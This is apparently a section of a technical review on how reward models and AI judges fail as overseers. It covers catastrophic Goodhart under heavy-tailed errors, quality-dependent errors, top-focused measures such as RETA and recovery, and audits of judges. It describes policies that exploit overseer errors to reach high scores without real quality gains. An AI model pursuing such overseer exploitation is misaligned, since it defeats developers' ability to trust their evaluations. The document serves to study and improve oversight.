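When scores lie between 0 and 1, an overseer also can't overrate an output by an enormous amount, even occasionally. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study overseers that can. They write the overseer's score as the expert score plus an error and ask how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. For example, power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal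 distributions are light-tailed.

Developers use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to outputs on which they trust the overseer. The penalty may fail when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, some policies have an arbitrarily high average overseer score at an arbitrarily small KL distance. These policies produce extremely high-scored outputs slightly more often and keep the rest of the distribution in its original proportions.

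If the overseer's scores start at 1 and the chance of a score exceeding t is 1/t³, the average score is 1.5. A policy that produces outputs scored above 1,000 in 1% of its answers raises the average to about 16.5, at a KL distance of 0.15 nats. Producing outputs scored above 100,000 in 0.01% of answers gives about the same average, at a distance of only 0.0024 nats. With an exponential tail, raising the average by the same amount in this way requires about 15 nats however far out in the tail the outputs lie, because the logarithm of the chance of exceeding a score falls in proportion to that score.

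Nearly all the answers in this example come from the same distribution as before, so if expert scores are light-tailed, the average expert score hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, where the overseer's score is enormous but the outputs are no better than at the start.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that these policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. In the example, the starting policy produces an output scored above 100,000 once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so an algorithm that learns from its own samples could reach such outputs only by moving towards them gradually.

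Heavy-tailed errors can also make selecting outputs above a score threshold useless, even when the overall correlation is very high. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) computed the average quality of the top-scored fraction for evenly spread expert scores and power-law errors. In their example, the standard deviation of the errors is 1/256 of that of the expert scores, which gives an overall correlation of 0.99999. As the threshold rose, average quality first improved, then fell sharply back to its level without selection. Expert scores cannot exceed 1, so only a large error can produce an extreme total score, and such an error is about as likely on a bad output as on a good one.

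For this kind of error, they warn against keeping a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, the smallest fraction to keep would be the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply to normally distributed errors, where stronger selection keeps helping at any positive correlation. If quality has a heavier tail than the errors, extreme scores mostly come from outstanding outputs, so the overseer becomes more reliable at the top.

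Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens gave ambiguous evidence. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was very unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02, whereas the theorem describes reaching high scores with little divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

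Bounding the scores removes the danger altogether, because a rubric score between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail. However, bounds do not protect against false positives. The overseer that puts the worst 1% on top also keeps its scores between 0 and 1. Bounds can also introduce an error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, clipping the rewards of a stock-trading agent would leave it with no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

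### Light-tailed errors that depend on quality

If errors are light-tailed and independent of the expert score, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the expected expert score without limit, provided that expert scores have no upper bound. The weight on an output shows why. It splits into two factors:

exp((expert score + error)/β) = exp(expert score/β) × exp(error/β).

With independent errors, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality. It therefore favours no level over another, and the policy's outputs improve exactly as much as they would at that β with a perfect overseer. The errors still have a price, because training also shifts the policy towards outputs with lucky errors, which uses up KL distance without improving anything. (The argument needs the average of exp(error/β) to be finite. It always is for normal errors, but for exponential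 ones it becomes infinite once β is small enough. With exponential errors and evenly spread quality, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that raising the threshold eventually stops helping but does no harm.)

A lack of information need not cause a decline either. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, an overseer that has learned from M comparisons allows a gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)) if all the compared outputs are possible answers to the prompt. For 300 comparisons this is 3.6σ, the most that any selection could gain at a KL distance of 6.4 nats. With a suitable choice of comparisons, the gain levels off as the KL distance grows, rather than collapsing.

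Once errors depend on quality, the second factor no longer averages out. Gans derives a formula for this case that drops the fixed map of *Chasing the Tail*, so outputs of equal quality can receive different scores. The formula gives each quality level an extra weight equal to the average of exp(error/β) among outputs at that level. Because of the exponential, the largest overestimates dominate this average, and underestimates do little to offset them.

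An overseer can therefore be unbiased at every quality level and still favour bad outputs because it scores them less consistently. If its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.05 on good outputs and 0.2 on bad ones, then at β = 0.1 good outputs get an extra weight of 1.1 and bad ones 7.4. At β = 0.05, the extra weights are 1.6 and about 3,000.

Kwa and colleagues give an example of the same effect with a score threshold. Expert scores follow a standard normal distribution. The overseer scores an output perfectly unless its expert score lies between −1 and 1, in which case it adds a normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. As the threshold rises, nearly all the outputs that pass come from this middle band, because a large error there is far more likely than an equally large expert score. They say the average expert score of the outputs that pass approaches 0,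 which would mean no gain from selection. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, since outputs at the upper edge of the band need the smallest errors to pass. Either way, the gain stays bounded, whereas with a perfect overseer it would keep growing as the threshold rose.

If the errors fall in a different band of expert scores, selecting the top-scored outputs can do harm instead of just failing to help. Suppose the overseer makes these errors only on outputs with expert scores between −2 and −1. Its overall correlation is 0.80, higher than the 0.52 in the original example. Among outputs that it scores above 2, truly good ones outnumber the misjudged ones by more than three to one. Above 4, the misjudged ones outnumber the good ones by sixteen to one. As the threshold rises further, the average expert score approaches −1, a full standard deviation worse than random choice, even though none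 of the errors is heavy-tailed.

When the overseer's errors have heavy tails, selecting for high scores can lower quality without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this by constructing errors that have the same average and variance at every quality level but a thicker tail on worse outputs. Measuring the average and spread of the overseer's errors at each quality level would not reveal the problem.

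Dependence between errors and expert scores isn't always harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that if the two are jointly normal, selection keeps improving quality even when they are correlated, as long as expert scores vary more than errors do. They also analyse heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest on the worst outputs. In that case, quality falls to its minimum as the threshold rises, and falls faster when the tail is lighter, so the thickness of the tail alone doesn't determine how much damage selection does.

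Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so they think the peak and decline that Gao and colleagues observed most likely occurred because errors depend on quality. In that case, training for high error brings out features that the reward model scores highly and the expert does not. They leave open the possibility that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

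## Measures that look only at the top-scored outputs

Several measures of an overseer's accuracy depend mainly on the outputs it scores highest. Some come from research on search engines, where users read only the first few results, and researchers designed others for reward models. These measures can rank the same two overseers differently, so it helps to compute them all on one small example.

### Eight answers and two overseers

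Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a prompt, with expert scores of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 1 and 0, for an average of 5. Overseer P ranks the worthless answer first and the other seven in the correct order. Overseer Q keeps the four best answers above the four worst but makes mistakes within each group. From the overseer's favourite down, the expert scores are:

- Overseer P: 0, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 1
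- Overseer Q: 7, 8, 6, 9, 1, 4, 5, 0

P and Q both order 21 of the 28 pairs correctly, so they have the same pairwise accuracy. But selecting the top-scored answer yields one worth 0 with P and one worth 7 with Q.

| Measure | P | Q | Perfect overseer | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 75% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0% | 0% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Precision at 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 25% |
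| Precision at 4 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Reciprocal rank of the best answer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| NDCG | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Recovery | −125% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Best-of-k curve, peak | 5.5 (k = 2) | 7.2 (k = 5) | 9.0 (k = 8) | 5.0 |
| Best-of-k curve, end score | 0.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| RETA, top quarter | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| RETA, top half | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

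**Top-1 accuracy** is the share of prompts on which the overseer and the expert choose the same best output. *RMGAP* (2026), a reward model benchmark, computes it on sets of one preferred answer and three rejected ones. Top-1 accuracy is stricter than pairwise accuracy because a single rejected answer ranked above the preferred one makes the whole set a failure. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) applies the same test to long research reports, in sets of two to four. Random guessing gets half of the pairs right but a quarter of the sets of four, so results for sets of different sizes are not comparable.

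**Precision at k** is the share of the overseer's top k answers that are also in the expert's top group. The **hit rate** is the number of these shared answers divided by the size of the expert's top group. The two are equal when both groups have k members, as in the table.

**Reciprocal rank** is one divided by the position at which the overseer places the expert's best answer, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages this over prompts. P places the best answer second and Q places it fourth, so P scores higher, with 1/2 against 1/4. The reversed version is one divided by the expert's rank of the overseer's first choice, which gives P 1/8 and Q 1/3. Only the reversed version is informative for selection, because it scores the answer that the user receives.

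**NDCG** (normalised discounted cumulative gain) adds up the expert scores along the overseer's list, giving less weight to later positions. It divides the score at position i by log₂(i + 1), so the second answer counts for 63% of its score and the eighth for 32%. It then divides the total by that of a perfect ordering, so the maximum is 1. The worst possible ordering of these eight answers still gets 0.63, so their NDCG can only range from 0.63 to 1.

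**Recovery**, which Landesberg uses to audit AI judges, is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the overseer achieves:

recovery = (score of the overseer's pick − average score) / (best score − average score).

When there are several prompts, each of the three scores is an average over them. Recovery is negative if the overseer does worse than picking at random.

The **best-of-k curve** shows the average expert score of the overseer's pick from k randomly drawn answers, for every k up to the size of the pool. For P, the scores from k = 1 to k = 8 are 5.0, 5.5, 5.0, 4.2, 3.3, 2.2, 1.1 and 0. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) summarise the curve by its peak and its end score, using pools of 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions. They also compute the squared difference between the pick's score and the best available answer's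 score, averaged over all values of k.

**RETA**, short for "reliable at η", is the average expert score of the fraction η of answers that the overseer scored highest, divided by the average expert score of all answers. A value of 1 means that the top fraction is no better than a random selection. The ratio is calculated for each prompt and then averaged across prompts. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure called tail excess, which subtracts the overall average instead of dividing by it.

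### What happens to a single disastrous pick

Recovery and the end score penalize P's mistake in full, because both depend only on the answer that selection returns. The squared error penalizes it even more. With all eight answers available, P's pick contributes 81 to the squared error and Q's contributes 4.

Top-1 accuracy does not distinguish between the two overseers, because it counts a pick worth 7 and a pick worth 0 as the same failure. Precision also ignores how bad a wrongly included answer is. The peak of the best-of-k curve does not show what happens at larger k. P's curve, for example, peaks above the average of 5 but ends at zero. A developer can judge an overseer by its peak only if they are free to stop at that k.

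When η is large, RETA hides the worthless answer at the top of P's ranking by averaging it with good ones. The top half of the ranking also contains three good answers, so RETA is 1.20 there, which makes the overseer look useful. RETA falls to 0.90 for the top quarter and to 0 for the top answer alone.

RETA also depends on where the expert's scale starts. If the expert added 5 points to every answer, Q's RETA for the top quarter would fall from 1.50 to 1.25, while its recovery would stay at 50%. RETA values from studies with different scales are therefore hard to compare.

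Averaging any of these measures over prompts can hide a terrible pick. If an overseer picks the answer worth 9 on 99 prompts and the answer worth 0 on one, its recovery is still 98%. When one terrible output could do serious harm, the share of picks below a minimum acceptable score is a more direct measure.

### The RETA study

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced RETA in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* and tested it on ten reward models. They chose 100 varied prompts from the test portion of Anthropic-Helpful, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, and had the chat model Llama-2-7B write 256 answers to each. GPT-4, serving as the expert, scored every answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer, and the researchers averaged ten such scores per answer.

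The usual way to test a reward model is to measure its accuracy on the dataset's own test pairs. The table compares this accuracy with pairwise accuracy on Llama's answers and with RETA for the top quarter. The last column gives the gain over random choice as a percentage of a perfect overseer's gain. A perfect overseer has a RETA of 1.184.

| Reward model | Accuracy on test pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | RETA, top quarter | Share of possible gain |
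|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 70.6% | 77.4% | 1.063 | 34% |
| DeBERTa-0.3B | 71.7% | 76.7% | 1.061 | 33% |
| Five models trained for the study | 71–75% | 72–76% | 1.054–1.057 | 29–31% |
| Ziya-7B | 65.7% | 72.0% | 1.039 | 21% |
| RAFT-3B | 83.3% | 42.8% | 1.036 | 20% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63.2% | 42.5% | 1.032 | 18% |

RAFT-3B has by far the best accuracy on the test pairs but the second-worst RETA. Starling-7B ranks eighth of the ten on test accuracy and has the best RETA. A developer who chose by test accuracy would have picked one of the worst models for selecting among Llama's answers.

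This evidence for top-focused measures is weaker than it seems. RAFT-3B's developers trained it specifically for this dataset, and Chen and colleagues suspect that test data leaked into its training. The rank correlation between test accuracy and RETA is 0.12 across all ten models, but 0.38 without RAFT-3B.

Pairwise accuracy on the policy's own answers, which gives no special weight to the top-scored ones, has a rank correlation of 0.90 with RETA. Both measures put the same two models first and the same two last. The clearest exception is Ziya-7B, which is about as accurate on pairs as the weakest of the five models trained for the study but has a much lower RETA. Chen and colleagues cite it as a reason to distrust pairwise accuracy. But for most of the models, testing on the right policy's answers mattered more than restricting the test to the top-scored ones.

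(The pairwise figures for RAFT-3B and Pythia-1.4B are puzzling. They are below the 50% expected from guessing, yet both models' top quarters are better than average. Either their errors are mostly among lower-scored answers, or the accuracy calculation counts ties as mistakes.)

The ranking of reward models also changes with η. DeBERTa-0.3B scores higher than Starling-7B when η is above about 1/3, but lower on narrower selections. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a small model can recognise broadly good answers but cannot pick out the very best. The RETA of both DeBERTa-0.3B and Ziya-7B starts to decline as η approaches zero. The estimates also become noisier there, because fewer answers contribute to each average.

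Chen and colleagues prefer RETA to the best-of-n curve because the curve depends on a single pick per prompt. When they plotted the quality of each reward model's second choice instead of its first, the curves looked very different. NDCG, computed from the expert's rank of the chosen answer, showed the same instability. An ensemble of three reward models ranked second of ten on its first choices but sixth on its second choices. A model with five scoring heads moved from seventh to second, and Starling-7B ranked first both times.

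Some of this instability is probably noise that more prompts would reduce. Averaging over the top quarter also reduces it, but changes what is measured. An answer from the top quarter is on average at the 87.5th percentile of the overseer's ranking, the same as the winner of best-of-7. In general, a top fraction η has the same average percentile as the winner of best-of-n when n = 2/η − 1, so best-of-64 corresponds to an η of about 3%. RETA at 1/4 is therefore a stable measure of fairly mild selection, and it cannot show whether an overseer puts a few terrible answers at the very top.

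The results also depend on the task. In a second test with 20 two-turn conversations, Ziya-7B moved up to second place, and several reward models did no better than random selection. To check RETA, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's top 64 answers with GPT-4's own, and the results agreed closely with RETA's. But the check isn't independent, because GPT-4 had also supplied the expert scores. Chen and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of the reward models, and they left the link between RETA and training results to later work.

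Gui and colleagues compared tail excess with ordinary ranking accuracy more directly. They used Frick and colleagues' answers to test 13 reward models on five kinds of task, for 65 combinations. In six of these, all on a set of programming problems called MBPP+, the top eighth of the reward model's ranking was worse than the average answer. In one of the six, Starling-7B's picks from 32 programs were correct 16.5 percentage points less often than random picks.

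Gui and colleagues then split the data in half, computed both measures on one half and checked on the other whether limiting n would have improved the results. It clearly would have in nine of 130 cases. Tail excess separated these nine from the others with an AUC of 0.983, which is the chance that it rates a random one of these nine as riskier than a random one of the others. Ranking accuracy over all the answers had an AUC of 0.972, and the difference was within the margin of error. They conclude that tail measures complement ranking accuracy but don't replace it.

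What a tail measure adds is information about the strength of selection at which trouble starts. In another of their tests, a reward model saw solutions to mathematics problems without the questions. Its top 1% of solutions were correct less often than average. Accuracy was highest at best-of-4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at best-of-256. (The change of input format may have contributed to this, because hiding the question in a different way caused no clear decline.)

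### Why the top of a ranking is expensive to check

All of these measures require expert scores for top-scored outputs, but a random sample contains few such outputs and can miss defects in how the overseer ranks them. Gui and colleagues prove that if two overseers differ only in the top fraction δ of their rankings, their best-of-n results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the expert's scale. A defect in the top 0.1% can therefore change the best-of-10 result by at most 1% of the scale, but the best-of-1,000 result by up to 63%. Testing with ten answers per prompt would hardly reveal it. For the same reason, Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising best-of-n curve beyond the largest pool tested.

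Labels on randomly chosen outputs can still be used if highly ranked outputs get more weight. For best-of-n, an output at quantile u of the overseer's ranking (0 is the bottom, 1 is the top) gets the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability density of the winner's quantile. But a few labels then dominate the estimate. By a standard approximation, m random labels give about as precise an estimate as m × (2n − 1)/n² labels on actual winners, or roughly 2m/n for large n.

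Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, measured how uncertain such estimates are. They used 3,973 school mathematics problems, with one randomly drawn, labelled answer to each, to estimate how often the winner of best-of-256 would be correct. By the approximation, these labels are equivalent to only 31 labels on winners. With one reward model as overseer and three policies, the 95% confidence intervals from weighting alone were 0.63 to 0.73 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a model that predicts correctness from the overseer's score narrowed the intervals to widths of 0.23 to 0.36, but these contained the true value only 85% to 90% of the time.

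Errors in the expert scores also matter more at the top, where the outputs compared are often close in quality. Suppose the expert scores for the answers worth 9 and 8 in the earlier example each have a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The expert would then put the two answers in the wrong order 24% of the time, and in those cases top-1 accuracy would count a perfect overseer's choice as a mistake. The end score is less sensitive, because random errors in the scores of the picks largely cancel over many prompts.

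Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If a fraction p of outputs are failures, the chance of finding none in m random labels is (1 − p)ᵐ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/m, so a sample with no failures gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/m on the failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this "rule of three" to safety tests. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the upper bound is 0.57%, and if 2,100 prompts produce none, it is 0.14%.

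Selection makes this gap more serious. Suppose an expert checks 300 random outputs and finds no bad ones that the overseer ranks at the top. Up to 1% of all outputs could still be bad outputs ranked at the top. If 1% are, 47% of best-of-64 winners will be bad, as with the earlier overseer that puts the worst 1% on top. If the expert instead checks 300 best-of-64 winners and finds no bad ones, at most about 1% of winners are bad. The expert would need to label about 19,000 random outputs to get the same assurance.

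### Which outputs to label

For best-of-n, it is usually most efficient to run the selection as planned and have the expert label the winners. Each label requires n outputs and n overseer scores, so the process is quick when the overseer is a reward model but slow when it is a person. A hundred labels are enough to estimate the share of acceptable winners to within about 10 percentage points.

If a developer already has a large ranked pool, the selection strength determines which part of it to label.

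| n | Top share supplying half of the winners | Top share supplying 95% of the winners | Value of 1,000 random labels, in labels on winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 53% | 438 |
| 16 | 4.2% | 17% | 121 |
| 64 | 1.1% | 4.6% | 31 |
| 256 | 0.27% | 1.2% | 8 |

For best-of-4, a label on a random output is a little under half as useful as a label on a winner. For best-of-64, labels on outputs below roughly the top 5% give the developer little information about the outputs users will see.

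The measures also differ in how many labels they need. The end score requires a label only for the pick, and one more label on a random answer to the same prompt shows whether selection helped. Recovery and top-1 accuracy require labels for all n answers, since nobody knows which is best until the expert has scored them all. A developer can save labels by scoring all the answers to only some of the prompts. When Landesberg reduced the labelled prompts from 5,000 to about 500, the 95% interval for recovery widened from 4.4 to 11.8 percentage points. Concentrating the labels on prompts where the judge's top scores were close gave a less precise estimate than choosing prompts at random.

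Labels on only the top-scored answers apply to just one overseer at one selection strength. Chen and colleagues labelled all 25,600 answers, so they can test any other reward model without more labelling. The labelling cost $199.30 with GPT-4 as the expert, less than one cent per answer. A human expert who spent ten minutes on each answer would need more than 4,000 hours. Labelling every answer is therefore realistic for comparing many overseers against an AI expert, but rarely for checking one overseer against people.

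Reinforcement learning needs fresh labels because the policy changes. It may later produce outputs that the starting policy almost never produced, and no pool drawn before training would contain enough of them. The equivalent of labelling the top-scored outputs is to have the expert score samples taken from the policy at several points during training. A random sample from the starting policy is still useful for the early stages, when selection is weak.

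## Audits of AI judges choosing among answers to the same prompt

Landesberg tested how well an AI judge performs best-of-n selection. The audit uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors chat with anonymous language models. The answers come from an earlier project that Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of the four candidate answers to each prompt, two under an ordinary system prompt and one under a different one, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B wrote the fourth. The judge, which Landesberg identifies as GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100 without seeing the others.

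| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 | not given | 0 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 | 0.23–0.30 | 0 |
| Pairs in the right order, ties counted as half | 55.2% | not given | 50% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% | 30.9–32.3% | 25% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 18.9–23.3% | 0% |

The judge achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain over random choice. The paper's other figures imply that a random answer had a value of about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 for the judge's pick and 0.85 for the best of the four answers.

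### Prompt averages and deviations

Any score is the sum of its prompt's average and the answer's deviation from that average. In this audit, differences between prompt averages account for 81% of the variance in the expert scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. The overall correlation combines agreement about the averages with agreement about the deviations, weighted by these shares:

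overall correlation = √(0.81 × 0.74) × correlation of averages + √(0.19 × 0.26) × within-prompt correlation.

The two weights are 0.77 and 0.22. The within-prompt correlation is 0.27, so the second term is only 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts, which can't help to choose among answers to the same prompt.

The formula also shows that the overall correlation is a poor measure of selection. If the judge agreed equally well about prompts, its overall correlation would still be 0.41 if its deviations were pure noise, making it useless for selection, and would rise only to 0.63 if they matched the expert's perfectly.

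A developer can raise a judge's overall correlation without improving any of its choices. Landesberg recalibrated the scores of five judges with a curve that never reverses the order of the scores. On average, the overall correlation rose by 23%, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

The results also depend on which candidates are included. The earlier project also collected a fifth answer to each prompt, from a model told to confuse and mislead the user. Including these answers raises the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge is no better at telling the four ordinary answers apart. It correctly orders 98% of the pairs that include one of these fifth answers, but only 68% of the ordinary pairs to which it gives different scores.

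### Ties at the top

The judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the expert scores tied in 16.1%. At least two answers tied for the judge's top score on 99% of a subsample of 500 prompts. The judge therefore mostly ruled out some answers and left the final choice among the rest to chance.

Which answers a judge ties matters more than how many it ties. Suppose two judges each tie three of four answers, so half of the six pairs are tied. The first ties the three worst and still picks the best answer every time. The second ties the three best, so it picks the best answer only a third of the time.

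The ties arise mainly because judges crowd their scores onto a few of the available levels, not because the scale has only 20 points. If a judge used 20 scores equally often and independently, only 5% of pairs would tie. Landesberg simulated coarser scales and found that going from continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, though five levels lowered it to 40.8%. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) found that in a public sample from the earlier project, 61% of the scores that the judge, GPT-4.1-nano, gave one model's answers were exactly 0.85.

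Sood also compared 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt. In the 20 pairs with a deliberately bad answer, the judge tied two and ordered the other 18 correctly. In the 29 pairs from similar models, it tied 21 and got four of the remaining eight right. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with a judge that can spot a bad answer but usually can't tell which of two decent ones is better.

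Breaking ties doesn't necessarily make a judge much more accurate. When Landesberg had the judge score every answer five times and averaged the results, the share of prompts with a tie at the top fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points because much of the extra resolution was noise.

### Asking the judge to compare answers

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to pick the better one. Landesberg tested this by showing the judge both answers at once and asking it to choose. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Among the pairs that had tied under separate scoring but had different expert scores, the judge nearly always chose one answer, and those choices were right 78.5% of the time.

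| Test | Judge | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best-of-4, 3,741 prompts, some comparisons | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best-of-4, 100 prompts, all six comparisons | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best-of-4, 40 prompts, all six comparisons | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The 61.2% overstates how well the method works, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs matched an ordinary answer with a deliberately bad one, which almost any judge gets right. The second test reused these comparisons, so on average it had fewer than two of the six possible comparisons for each prompt.

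In the stricter tests, where the judge compared every answer with every other, comparisons did worse than separate scores and used more than twice as many tokens. These tests are too small to establish that comparisons are worse. Scaling the main test's margin of error to their sizes gives roughly ±16 points for 100 prompts and ±25 for 40. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that the large gain on pairs carries over to best-of-4.

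### Which model was the judge

The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the main test. Scoring answers one at a time, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% of the possible gain on 40 prompts but 21.0% on 5,000. Sampling error can't plausibly account for the gap, and Landesberg doesn't explain it.

One explanation is that the main test's judge scores came from a weaker model. In Landesberg and Narayan's project, GPT-4.1-nano was the judge and GPT-5 supplied the scores they treated as correct. Landesberg separately tested GPT-4.1-nano against the newer GPT-5.2 and found correlations of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, very close to the main test's 0.47 and 0.27. The match isn't complete, because recovery in the separate test was only 2%. If GPT-4.1-nano did produce the main scores, the headline result describes a cheap judge. Part of the gain from comparisons would then come from switching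 to a stronger model, the same one that supplied the expert scores.

Landesberg took the expert scores as stored from the earlier project, so they are almost certainly GPT-5's, and no person graded the answers for this audit. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-5 score each answer once, at a setting that makes its output vary from run to run. That noise hardly affects the overall correlation, because prompts differ so much, but it matters within a prompt, where the expert scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.1. If repeated scores for the same answer varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, a quarter of the within-prompt variance would be noise, and even a judge that measured each answer's true quality exactly could not reach a within-prompt correlation above about 0.86. Recovery would also look too low, because noise would sometimes give the highest expert score to an answer that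 wasn't the best.

### Other judges and fresh samples

Landesberg repeated the audit with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Pairs tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
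| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

AI judges can select well. GPT-5.2 recovers more than two thirds of the possible gain, though part of its lead may come from being related to GPT-5.

Overall correlation is a better guide to these judges than the audit's headline suggests. Read as a forecast of recovery, it is too high for every judge, by 11 to 23 points. But it ranks the five judges in the same order as their recovery, so a developer using it to choose among them would have picked the best. Within-prompt correlation swaps the second and third.

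In the normal model without ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. This forecast is within about 6 points of the observed recovery for all five judges. In the main test, the forecast was 27% and the observed recovery was 21%. Landesberg attributes the 6-point gap to ties, extreme values and uneven noise. The share due to ties is unclear, because the correlation of 0.27 already reflects tied scores, and Claude Sonnet 4 beat its forecast while tying 60% of pairs. The judge in the main test fell 79 points short of perfect selection, and under the normal model the low correlation alone explains 73 of those points.

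The forecast is less reliable on other data. On 512 mathematics problems, with answers marked right or wrong, the within-prompt correlation (0.30) and recovery (30%) were both close to the model's predictions. Prompts accounted for only 30% of the variance in correctness, and the overall correlation of 0.38 was less inflated. But two other datasets had nearly equal within-prompt correlations, 0.63 and 0.62, and very different recovery: 87% in the first, which had sets of four answers, and 50% in the second, which had pairs.

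The answers in the main test were all written in advance by models that differed in size or instructions, whereas developers usually draw several samples from one model. Landesberg tried this on 24 prompts, drawing four new answers to each from Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the expert. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. With so few prompts, the margin of error on recovery is about 30 percentage points, so the result is compatible with both no gain and the 29% that the normal model predicts.

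### Weak ranking and false positives

A judge that is weak at ranking answers to the same prompt can have the same recovery as a judge that gives some bad answers top scores, but only these false positives make the chosen answer worse as n grows. When scores are tied or uninformative, a larger n just wastes computation.

Landesberg's audit doesn't separate the two. It fixes n at 4, where the KL distance is at most 0.64 nats, and it averages the results over all prompts, so a few terrible picks would not stand out.

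The closest thing to evidence of false positives comes from prompts where the judge's average score was between 0.8 and 0.9. On these prompts, the judge's pick fell 0.103 short of the best answer when it led by more than 0.10, and 0.081 short when the top score was tied. But on prompts with lower average scores, the pick fell less short when it had a clear lead, and clear leads were rare throughout. Testing for false positives would require larger pools of answers.

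Average agreement can also hide a judge's leniency. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five AI judges with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always said "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. The study therefore checked agreement separately on the criteria physicians had marked unmet. In best-of-n, a judge that passed everything would only create ties, but one that wrongly passed only some answers would push those answers to the top.

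### Audits against human ratings

Researchers who test automatic scoring of translations against human ratings have long distinguished correlations computed within each source sentence from those computed across all translations. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), an annual competition for such scoring methods historically averaged the per-sentence correlations, pooled all the translations in 2021, and used both approaches in 2022. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that correlations with human ratings were lower among translations of the same sentence. As a check, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses an extreme scoring method that sees only the source sentence and so gives all its translations the same score.

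Correlation isn't always lower among answers to the same prompt than overall. In English-to-Russian results from *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), one method ranks first by its correlation among translations of the same sentence (0.47) and sixth by its overall correlation (0.42).

In a larger comparison with people, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) tested AI judges against ratings by workers with experience in the relevant occupation. The workers rated AI answers to workplace tasks on a nine-point scale, with about five answers per task. Across 33 judge set-ups, the median accuracy on pairs of answers was 63.1%, counting ties as half right, and the best was about 66%. A simple word-frequency model trained on about 37,000 of the ratings reached 64.3%.

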